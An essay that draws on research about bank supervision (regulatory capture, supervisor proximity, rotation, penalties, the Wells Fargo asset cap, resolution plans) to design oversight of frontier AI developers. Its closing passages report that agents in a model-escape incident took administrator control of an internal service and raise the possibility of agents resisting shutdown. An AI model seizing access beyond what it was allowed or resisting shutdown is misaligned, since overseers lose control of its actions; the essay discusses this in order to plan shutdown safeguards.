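Supervisors spend more time at risky banks, so a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using differences in bank size between the Federal Reserve's twelve districts. The district boundaries have stayed the same since 1913, while banks have grown very unevenly. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the St Louis district had $26 billion of assets, and the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A $20 billion bank could therefore be one of the most important in the St Louis district but a minor one in New York.

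Hirtle and colleagues used supervisors' confidential time records and found that roughly the five largest banks in each district got more than twice the hours that their size, complexity and ratings would predict. They then matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower by size in other districts, and compared the two groups from 1991 to 2014.

Bad loans as a share of lending were about 25% lower at the closely watched banks, though this result was only marginally significant. Their earnings were about 40% less volatile. The gap was widest in downturns, when bank failures do the most harm. The closely watched banks were also no less profitable and grew no more slowly. The study estimates that 20% more supervisory hours made a bank safer by about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would.

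That is a large effect for a modest amount of staff time, so it deserves some suspicion. The leading bank in a region may be cautious because it is afraid of losing loyal customers. Hirtle and colleagues matched banks on their share of local deposits, and their results held up under further checks, but they acknowledge they cannot rule this out. They also cannot tell what the supervisors did with the extra hours.

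Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, used the same kind of time records to study all the bank holding companies the Federal Reserve supervises. They looked for changes in supervisory hours that had nothing to do with the bank itself, such as when a bank gets fewer hours because other banks in its district need more. They estimate that doubling a bank's hours in one year reduces its chance of severe stress in the next by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%, and by 8 points for the worst-rated banks.

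Severe stress here means the bank failed or received a failing rating. Supervisors assign the ratings, so the measure partly reflects their opinions. This is less of a concern because Eisenbach and colleagues found similarly large effects on very low earnings and on failure alone. Hours are still a crude measure, since examiners may spend them working through what Tarullo describes as a checklist.

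After the 2007–2009 crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half and shifted attention towards larger banks. According to the study's model, risk fell less at the large banks than it rose at the small ones, so the average bank became riskier. The shift may still have been worthwhile, because a large bank's failure does much more damage. An AI agency that put nearly all its staff into teams for five developers would be making the same tradeoff, and would know very little about any other developer.

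### What happens when supervisors move away

Neither of these studies distinguishes time supervisors spend near a bank from time they spend working on it from another city. *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2024) comes closer to testing proximity. Between 2002 and 2013, American bank regulators closed some local offices and transferred the banks they supervised to more distant offices. The paper compares those banks with others in the same county whose supervisors had not moved.

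Banks became riskier once their supervisors were further away, whereas they should have become safer if closeness mainly led to capture. Their lending rose by 6–10%, much of it in risky categories such as commercial property. Banks whose supervisors' offices closed before the 2008–2009 crisis had more bad loans and were more likely to fail during it. They had also recognised losses later and paid higher dividends, which suggests that the distant supervisors knew less about the loans or found it harder to press the banks. The regulators seem to have chosen which offices to close based on falling workloads elsewhere in the region, so the banks' own condition probably doesn't explain the result.

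Gopalan, Kalda and Manela also find in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* that banks took more risk after a supervisor's field office closed. These banks paid out cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same place. The effect was larger where the closure lengthened the drive between bank and supervisor, according to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017).

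A much more abrupt case occurred in 1983, when the regional supervisor of savings and loan associations moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) reports that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department refused to go, and two field agents had to cover almost 500 institutions. The economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche later found that the institutions took more risk. This shows the effect of losing most of the experienced staff at once more than the effect of distance. An AI agency should probably worry more about losing staff too, because a few developers could hire away most of its specialists within a year.

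In all these cases, however, "close" meant that the supervisor had an office nearby. Lim and colleagues chose to study community banks, whose examiners travel to them. An examiner who drives over from the next town has far less chance to absorb the bank's outlook than one who has had a desk there for four years. The studies are good evidence against moving supervisors far away, but much less informative about embedding them.

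### What happened when a lenient regulator closed

*The death of a regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2024) studies supervisory strictness instead of distance. The Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw savings and loan associations and similar mortgage lenders. It had a reputation for leniency, and its income came from fees from the institutions it supervised, some of which could have switched to another regulator. Congress abolished it after the financial crisis, and other agencies took over its institutions in 2011.

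Granja and Leuz confirm that the new supervisors were stricter, then compare the institutions' lending with that of banks whose supervisor had not changed. The institutions formerly under the thrift office increased their small-business lending by about 10%, although one might expect strict supervisors to discourage lending. Well-capitalised institutions accounted for most of the increase, and Granja and Leuz think the new supervisors pushed managers to run their lending better.

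More lending does not necessarily mean more safety, and these institutions may have had unusual room to branch out from mortgages. The study still weakens the common assumption that strict supervision must reduce lending. It is also relevant to designing an AI agency that depends on fees, because if developers could choose between two regulators, each would have a reason to be the more agreeable one.

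### Why the largest banks are hardest to study

This evidence supports few conclusions about JPMorgan Chase or Citigroup. Hirtle and colleagues had to leave out the largest banks because no similar bank received less attention from supervisors. The largest bank they matched had just under $100 billion in assets. Eisenbach and colleagues include the largest banks, but one of their three sources of variation applies only to banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Their estimate for a bank like Citigroup therefore depends heavily on the model's assumptions about how the effect changes with size.

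The error could go in either direction. A giant bank already has a team watching it, so one more hour of supervision may reveal little. But the bank does so many things that there may be much more left to find. It also has more to offer an examiner who might want a job there.

Comparison would be even harder with only five AI developers. An agency could reduce this problem from the start by randomizing part of its schedule, as the Bank of Italy does with some of its inspections. If it planned to examine how each developer stores model weights, it could randomly choose which one to examine first, then check six months later whether that developer had changed its practices more than those still waiting. One such comparison would prove almost nothing, but fifty small examinations over several years might show which kinds lead developers to make changes.

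### Jobs, pay and a shared outlook

Regulatory capture can work through an examiner's material interests, above all the hope of a better-paid job at the bank, or through the examiner's outlook. The law professor James Kwak calls the second kind cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013). He argues that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, admire for their status, or know socially, even when nobody offers them anything. An examiner who has the same degree as the bank's risk manager, earns a third as much and eats lunch with him twice a week may come to find his arguments convincing.

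An examiner who comes to agree with a bank may have been captured or may have learned something from its good arguments, and no test can tell which in a single case. One can look for a pattern across cases, though, and insiders have sometimes described one. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision before the financial crisis. The staff he interviewed described too much deference to the banks, and one claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. They were speaking with hindsight, but their accounts concern the large banks that the statistical studies leave out.

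The evidence on regulators' moves to private-sector jobs is mixed. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used CVs posted online to trace the careers of American bank regulators, and found that more of them left for the private sector when banks were doing well. As Eisenbach and colleagues point out, this leaves agencies short of staff at the end of a boom, when risks have had years to build up.

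Lucca, Seru and Trebbi also found that more examiners left in periods when regulators were punishing banks more often. If banks mostly hired examiners to reward leniency, departures should have fallen in those periods. A simpler explanation is that banks facing strict supervisors pay for people who understand supervision, which gives an ambitious examiner some reason to be demanding. But the study compares whole states and periods, so it can't show whether a particular examiner went easy on the bank that later hired her.

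Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) studied records of individual patent examiners' decisions and found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later employed them. Patent examiners decide mostly alone, whereas a bank examiner's findings usually go through several other people. I suspect that explains much of the difference in results between patent and bank examiners, and it suggests that an agency should worry most about decisions that one person can make alone, including decisions not to investigate.

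### What congressional auditors found at the Comptroller's office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the OCC guards against capture in its programme for large banks, where many examiners work inside the bank. GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019) lists several sensible OCC policies, such as moving lead examiners to a different bank every five years, having other staff review findings before the bank receives them, and removing people with conflicts of interest from a case.

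The OCC asked employees about their finances but had no policy of checking this information for conflicts of interest when it chose a team to examine a bank, according to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). Examiners also did not have to record important conversations with bankers, or the internal discussions that led to a decision about enforcement. American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture* adds that teams had to delete drafts of key documents. If a manager softened a finding after a call from the bank, an outsider might find no trace of the call, the discussion or the original wording. The Federal Reserve's rules on disagreement are much better on this point.

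The GAO made nine recommendations. *Over objections by bank regulator, GAO makes nine recommendations* (regreport.info, 2019) reports that the OCC agreed with one, disagreed with five and took no position on the rest. According to the compliance company Ncontracts, the OCC's main objection to keeping more records was that examiners talk to large banks far too often to write everything down, and that staff would speak less freely if they had to. Less open conversation would be a real drawback, but an agency could record only the conversations that changed a decision, which would be a small share of them.

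The GAO reviewed policies and did not measure whether examiners had been lenient. Its findings therefore show that capture could have gone unnoticed at the OCC, but not that it happened.

### What each safeguard costs

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills takes safeguards from banking. Most of them reduce capture by limiting how well supervisors know the firm, so the studies of closeness are directly relevant to whether these safeguards are worthwhile.

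An obvious drawback of rotation is that each new supervisor has to learn the firm. If that takes a year, a team spends a fifth of its time learning under five-year terms and half under two-year terms. A team of 15 on five-year terms could limit the disruption by replacing three people every year instead of everyone at once. Agencies believe in rotation. The GAO criticised the FDIC in 2024 for allowing the managers in charge of its large banks to stay with the same bank for years, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. But the case for rotation rests mostly on that belief. It is plausible that a newcomer asks questions her predecessor had stopped asking, but it is hard to find a study that isolates the effect.

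There is better evidence on moving supervisors off-site than on any other safeguard against capture, and most of it is unfavourable. Banks whose supervisors moved away took more risk. Distance might do less harm in AI supervision, because a developer's logs are easier to share remotely than a small bank's knowledge of its local borrowers. But off-site supervisors would miss the useful things engineers admit in casual conversation. Basing supervisors at their own agency and sending them to the developer for part of each week seems a better compromise than keeping them away.

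A cooling-off period stops an examiner from joining a bank for some time after supervising it. Federal law already requires one year for a bank's most senior examiners, and Wills suggests several years. The restriction doesn't reduce what examiners know while they are in the job, but it makes the job less attractive, perhaps most of all to people with the best alternatives. Agencies have also been slow to learn whether it is needed. *Report outlines risks of 'regulatory capture' related to documentation of bank examiners'* (regreport.info, 2020) explains that the GAO found in 2020 that the FDIC had no process for collecting information on where departing employees were going to work. Without that information, the FDIC could not easily tell whose past examinations to recheck.

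Horizontal examinations help because a supervisory team that has become too friendly with its bank will stand out when specialists ask the same question at seven other banks. These specialists know each bank less well than a dedicated team does, so the examinations work best as a supplement to dedicated teams. The Federal Reserve's reliance on horizontal examinations reflects what officials thought had gone wrong before 2008, but it doesn't show whether the examinations work.

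There is better evidence on dividing the work among overlapping agencies, but it is mixed. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) used this to compare them and found that state examiners applied the same rules more leniently, apparently because they worried more about the local economy. A second agency can therefore correct the first. But Lim and colleagues also cite research showing that banks that switch regulators receive better ratings and then fail more often. Overlap seems to help when both agencies examine the firm and to do harm when the firm can choose between them. It also makes the firm answer the same questions twice, and each agency may assume that the other has dealt with a problem.

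Peer review takes time, and a reviewer who doesn't know the firm may talk an examiner out of a correct finding. A larger problem is that reviewers normally see only what the examiner wrote down, so they can't catch a weakness at the firm that a captured examiner chose to leave out. An agency could address this by having reviewers repeat a few examinations that found nothing.

Wills also suggests appointing a devil's advocate and hiring people who think differently. Both measures would preserve almost all of the supervisors' knowledge of the firm. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) suggest that hiring such people works better, because a person who really disagreed made others think harder than someone assigned to play the part. People discount an objection if they know that the person raising it was told to. An agency would probably do better to hire a few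 sceptics and protect them than to have its staff take turns as devil's advocate.

### Recruiting supervisors for AI

Both kinds of capture would be harder to prevent in AI. A bank examiner who wants to leave can choose from hundreds of banks and avoid the one she supervises. An AI supervisor's obvious private employers are the five developers, and if she rotates between them, she will soon have supervised several. Under a strict cooling-off rule, she could then hardly use her skills in industry.

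The pay gap is also wide. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year (the top being a little under $200,000), including an allowance for technical skills. Anthropic was advertising research engineering jobs in the United States at more than $300,000, before any shares. The Institute still had more than 100 technical staff, some of them from the leading companies, which supports Wills's view that good people will accept less money to do this work, though it doesn't show that they will stay. Congress has partly addressed the problem for American banking agencies by letting them set their own pay scales above the ordinary civil service, and an AI agency could have the same power.

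An agency could also pay departing staff to wait before joining a developer. If a fifth of its 150 staff left each year and it gave each of them $300,000 to wait twelve months, the payments would cost $9 million a year, or 6% of the $150 million budget estimated earlier. This would be an unusual expense for a government agency, but a much smaller one than the harm done by supervisors who spend their last year hoping for a job offer from a developer.

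Share ownership is a more awkward problem because it affects people joining the agency as well as those leaving it. Many of the best candidates have worked for a developer and may own shares in it, so banning them would exclude much of the available talent. Assigning them to a rival would still leave a conflict of interest, since they would profit if the rival's model came out late. The agency would have to make them sell all holdings connected with AI developers. Where a private company restricts sales, it would have to keep them off decisions about individual developers until they can sell. It should also check for conflicts before it appoints a team, which the OCC did not do.

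Cultural capture may be the hardest kind to address. METR already discloses strong social ties between its staff and employees of AI companies, and a new agency would draw its staff from much the same circle. Many people in that circle are more worried about AI than the public is, so their shared outlook would not necessarily make them lenient. But they might trust a developer whose employees share their worries and talk about them in the same terms, and be needlessly hard on one whose employees don't. Because so few developers compete, this favouritism could decide who leads the market, and the supervisors might sincerely think of it as good judgement.

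Hiring supervisors from outside the AI field would help prevent capture. Bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and accident investigators know how companies conceal problems from themselves, and they could learn enough about AI in a year or two to ask good questions if they worked beside specialists.

The evidence from banking also suggests that the dedicated team should stay close to the firm, because that is how it learns about the firm. The danger lies mostly in what one person can decide or leave unmentioned, so someone else should make the important decisions and sometimes repeat the team's work. The ECB does something similar when it has outsiders lead its inspections, and its coordinators can call on inspectors from twenty-one countries. This is harder in AI, where the outsider may be a former colleague of the people she is inspecting.

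## What makes a bank obey, and what would make an AI developer obey

A supervisor who finds a problem still has to get the company to fix it. Bank supervisors mostly do this through letters and conversations that have no legal force. Banks usually comply because the same officials can make things harder for them in many other ways.

If a bank ignores a matter requiring attention, its supervisors can lower its rating. Tarullo explains that a low rating can raise what a bank pays for deposit insurance and require it to get approval before changing its directors or senior managers. Banks also need permission to merge, and an agency can refuse if it doubts the quality of a bank's management. Mergers often have to happen quickly, so a bank that is about to apply for permission may work much harder on its supervisors' complaints, without the supervisors having to threaten anything.

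### The ladder of penalties

If a bank doesn't do what the agencies request, they can penalize it. The table lists the main penalties, roughly from mildest to most severe, with a hypothetical equivalent of each for an AI developer.

| Penalty | What it means for a bank | Possible equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Private agreement | The bank signs a memorandum promising certain repairs | A promise to repeat a flawed safety test |
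| Cease-and-desist order | The bank must stop or correct a practice | An order to stop a kind of test until the developer has secured it |
| Money penalty | The bank or an individual pays a fine | The same |
| Removal of officers | An executive or director has to leave | Removal of an executive who hid an incident |
| Limits on new activities | The bank needs permission to enter certain businesses | A limit on the computing power used for new models |
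| Refusal of a merger | The bank cannot buy another bank | The developer cannot buy a rival |
| Closure | The bank loses its charter or its deposit insurance | The developer may no longer train or run frontier models |

The agencies can start anywhere in the table. The Federal Reserve matches the penalty to the weakness, and may issue a formal order if a bank breaks a private agreement. It generally publishes formal orders, so shareholders and customers learn about them.

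Limits on new activities matter most to conglomerates like Citigroup. Since 1999, a company that owns both a commercial bank and an investment bank has had to keep its banks "well managed", and Congress later applied the same test to the parent company. A company that fails the test must sign an agreement with the Federal Reserve, and it needs approval before entering certain financial businesses or buying companies in them. The Federal Reserve usually keeps these agreements secret because they would reveal the bank's rating. Since January 2026, the Federal Reserve has used a looser definition of "well managed", which makes these limits easier to avoid.

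Prompt corrective action makes some of these steps compulsory when a bank is short of capital. For most other faults, officials decide whether to act.

### Why Congress added milder penalties

Before 1966, the Comptroller had little to threaten a national bank with except closure, which was often too drastic to use. The FDIC had a similar problem, because ending a bank's deposit insurance would soon have closed the bank too. Tarullo points out that when a bank failed in the 1960s, its supervisors might have seen the danger but had no usable way to make the bank change.

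Congress added the milder penalties of 1966 and 1978 to the section of the law that already let the FDIC withdraw a bank's insurance. The section's heading still refers only to the termination of insured status.

An AI regulator whose only strong power was to forbid a model would be in the Comptroller's old position. Suppose a flaw in a developer's monitoring creates a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage, and fixing it would cost $50 million. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the developer should fix it. But if withdrawing the model would cost its users and the developer $5 billion, a sensible regulator would leave the model in use, and the developer would know that. A $200 million fine is a more believable threat because the money goes to the government instead of being lost, and the fine is large enough to make fixing the flaw worthwhile.

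A drastic power can still have some effect. Before 1966, examiners persuaded many banks to change, and a developer can't be sure that a regulator will hold back from using such a power. In June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, although it relented within weeks. But a regulator whose only penalty is drastic would have trouble showing developers that it takes a moderate fault seriously.

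### How the Federal Reserve stopped Wells Fargo from growing

Wells Fargo received the best-known recent penalty short of closure. Under pressure to meet sales targets, its employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In 2016 federal and local authorities fined the bank $185 million, less than 1% of what it earned the following year.

On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve went much further and barred Wells Fargo from growing. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) explains that the bank had pursued growth without managing its main risks, and that its board had not heard about serious problems as it should have. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, but its total assets could not exceed their level at the end of 2017. Business Standard's *Yellen's blow to Wells Fargo* puts that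 level at $1.95 trillion and adds that the Federal Reserve would measure the bank's assets as an average over two quarters.

Wells Fargo said it had 60 days to submit plans for a more effective board and better risk management. Outside experts then had to review the changes by 30 September 2018. Paul Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve’s Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* notes that the experts had to be acceptable to the Federal Reserve, and that a second review would follow once the changes had become routine. The Federal Reserve could lift the cap after a satisfactory first review, but the rest of the order would stay in force.

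The Federal Reserve also announced that the bank would replace four directors within the year, although the order did not require this. In 2017, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Federal Reserve to use its legal power to remove twelve directors. Evidently it could get some of them to leave without using that power.

Under the original deadline, the cap might have lasted less than a year, but it lasted more than seven. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted it on 3 June 2025, after completing its own assessment of the bank and reviewing the outside experts' work. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026.

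The cap cost Wells Fargo fairly little at first. *Janet Yellen's Last Act at the Federal Reserve* (Wieczner 2018) reports that the bank expected to lose $300 million to $400 million in 2018, compared with a net income of $22.2 billion. But the cost rose as its rivals grew. JPMorgan Chase's assets increased from about $2.5 trillion at the end of 2017 to $4 trillion at the end of 2024. Wells Fargo could not end the penalty by paying once and carrying on as before.

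The long delay suggests that even a strong incentive cannot quickly repair a badly run company. The cap also did not prevent all misconduct. In June 2025 House Financial Services Committee Democrats published a letter listing other cases against the bank, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in its investment clients' best interest. The cap also had a downside for the public because it limited lending. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve relaxed it so that Wells Fargo could make more emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

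An AI regulator could copy the basic design by letting the company keep serving existing customers but stopping it from expanding the risky activity until it has made a specified repair. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, a regulator might have limited OpenAI to running 50 agents at once in cyberattack tests until outside experts approved the test environment. A cap on all training would be much harsher. A developer that could not train a larger model for six months might lose its lead, and after seven years it would probably no longer be a frontier developer. The regulator could therefore get results with a much shorter cap than the Federal Reserve needed, but it would also face more pressure to give in.

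### What the state gives a bank

Banks accept supervision partly because they get a charter, deposit insurance and access to Federal Reserve loans in return. A bank that gave all this up would lose most of its cheap funding.

AI developers receive nothing comparable, so it is less clear what a state could withhold. They depend on governments for some things, but withholding most of these would be a poor penalty. A successful developer could manage without government contracts. Refusing a permit for a new data centre would hurt it only years later. Governments can help developers protect their models from foreign spies, but withholding that help would endanger everyone else.

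A better privilege would be protection from lawsuits over accidents, which the original version of California's SB 813 offered certified developers. Developers would value it, and the state could withdraw it from a careless company without taking the product away from users. But a developer would have less reason to prevent accidents while it had the protection.

Registration could become another useful privilege. Hadfield proposes registering autonomous agents as well as frontier models. If banks and hospitals could use only registered agents, a developer would have a strong commercial reason to keep its registration. Registration would give regulators little leverage over a model that only the developer's own staff used.

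### Permission to train as a charter for AI

AI developers have no equivalent of a bank charter. Wills would create one by making supervision a condition of permission to train a large model. Officials could then demand information without first proving in court that a developer had caused harm. The condition would apply even to a developer that never planned to release its model.

Bennett's essay, *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, notes that Wills would let supervisors undo a model's release as well as delay it. Those powers alone would put them in a better position than the early Comptrollers. A statute should also include fines and the removal of executives, because even a delay may be too severe a response to a small fault.

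Revoking a developer's licence to train would stop its next model but leave it with its latest one, which might be dangerous. Supervisors would therefore also need authority over how the company released its models and used them internally. Attaching conditions to the company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan favour, would make this easier than attaching them to a single training run.

The state would also have to know who was training frontier models. The campaign group ControlAI proposes licensing the suppliers of computing power too, and requiring them to track their hardware and identify their customers. A supplier could then report an unlicensed developer or cut it off. This should work fairly well while frontier training needs huge data centres, but less well if developers learn to do it with far fewer chips.

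The hardest problem is whether a government would revoke a leading developer's licence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and President Trump's chief adviser on AI, has said that "the risk of not being first is high". A government that believes this would be as reluctant to stop OpenAI from training as to let JPMorgan Chase fail, and OpenAI would know it. The regulator would then have to rely mostly on the milder penalties to make OpenAI obey.

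### What authorities can do in December 2026

The European Commission has the strongest powers designed to make AI developers comply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €30 billion in turnover could be fined up to €900 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

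So far the Commission has asked AI companies for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said her staff had learned of some incidents from the press. She also said that the companies don't always know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission could open investigations next.

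It is doubtful whether these powers cover the Hugging Face attack. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore think the Act does not apply to the attack. But a Commission official says in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules, which do not apply during testing, do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico says this interpretation could lead to the first court battles over the law.

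Even if the official is right, the Commission might be able to act against a developer after an escape but not order it to secure its tests beforehand. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can act before depositors lose money. The power to restrict access is also limited, because a model that Europeans could no longer buy might still be running in California.

The US federal government has no comparable body. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, with Clayton as its head. His announcement did not specify its authority, and nothing published by then gave it a role in enforcing the White House Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes its job as coordinating the government's response rather than regulating in the usual sense.

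The Force has until about the beginning of February 2027, 120 days in all, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says the Force will also review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and recommend better responses "under existing authorities". Those authorities include the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. Clayton thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

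Clayton has cited finance as a precedent, because regulators such as the Federal Reserve worked out models of risk with the industry. But banks had good reason to cooperate with regulators that could restrict their business. The Super Intelligence Force would have to rely on goodwill or on other agencies' powers.

### Planning for a bank's failure and for a dangerous model

A threat to close a very large bank is believable only if the government could close it without causing a crisis. After 2008 Congress therefore required the largest banks to write resolution plans, or living wills, for failing in an orderly way. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the plans together. If a bank fails to correct a serious deficiency, the agencies can restrict its activities and sometimes make it sell parts of its business. In December 2016 they barred Wells Fargo from setting up foreign banks or buying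 non-bank companies until it improved its plan, and they lifted the restriction the following April.

A plan may still go unused in a crisis. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but arranged for UBS to buy the bank instead. None of the eight American banks has had to use its plan.

A supervisor could require an AI developer to plan how it would withdraw a dangerous model. The plan would cover who could order a shutdown at any hour, where every copy of the model was running, and how staff would cancel the passwords its agents were using. It would also cover how to preserve the logs for investigators and move important customers, such as hospitals, to an older model. The supervisor could make the developer rehearse the plan, which would be much easier than rehearsing the failure of a bank.

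Preparing customers for a withdrawal would also make the threat more believable. In the earlier example, withdrawing the model would have cost $5 billion to prevent $1 billion of expected damage. If most customers could switch to an older model within a day, the cost might fall to $500 million, and the regulator would have good reason to go ahead.

The plan should also cover the developer's bankruptcy. A bankrupt company normally has to sell its assets for as much as it can get, and the developer's most valuable asset might be the weights of its best model. A law could restrict who may buy them.

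A shutdown plan works only while the developer controls every copy of the model. OpenAI could lock away its prototype after the Hugging Face attack because the model was on the company's own machines. If a thief had copied the weights, the plan could only help other people defend themselves, for example by listing whom to warn and what the model could do. AI agents might also resist a shutdown, unlike a bank being wound up. OpenAI's agents had taken administrator control of an internal service before anyone stopped them. The developer would therefore need a power or network cutoff that its agents could not reach.
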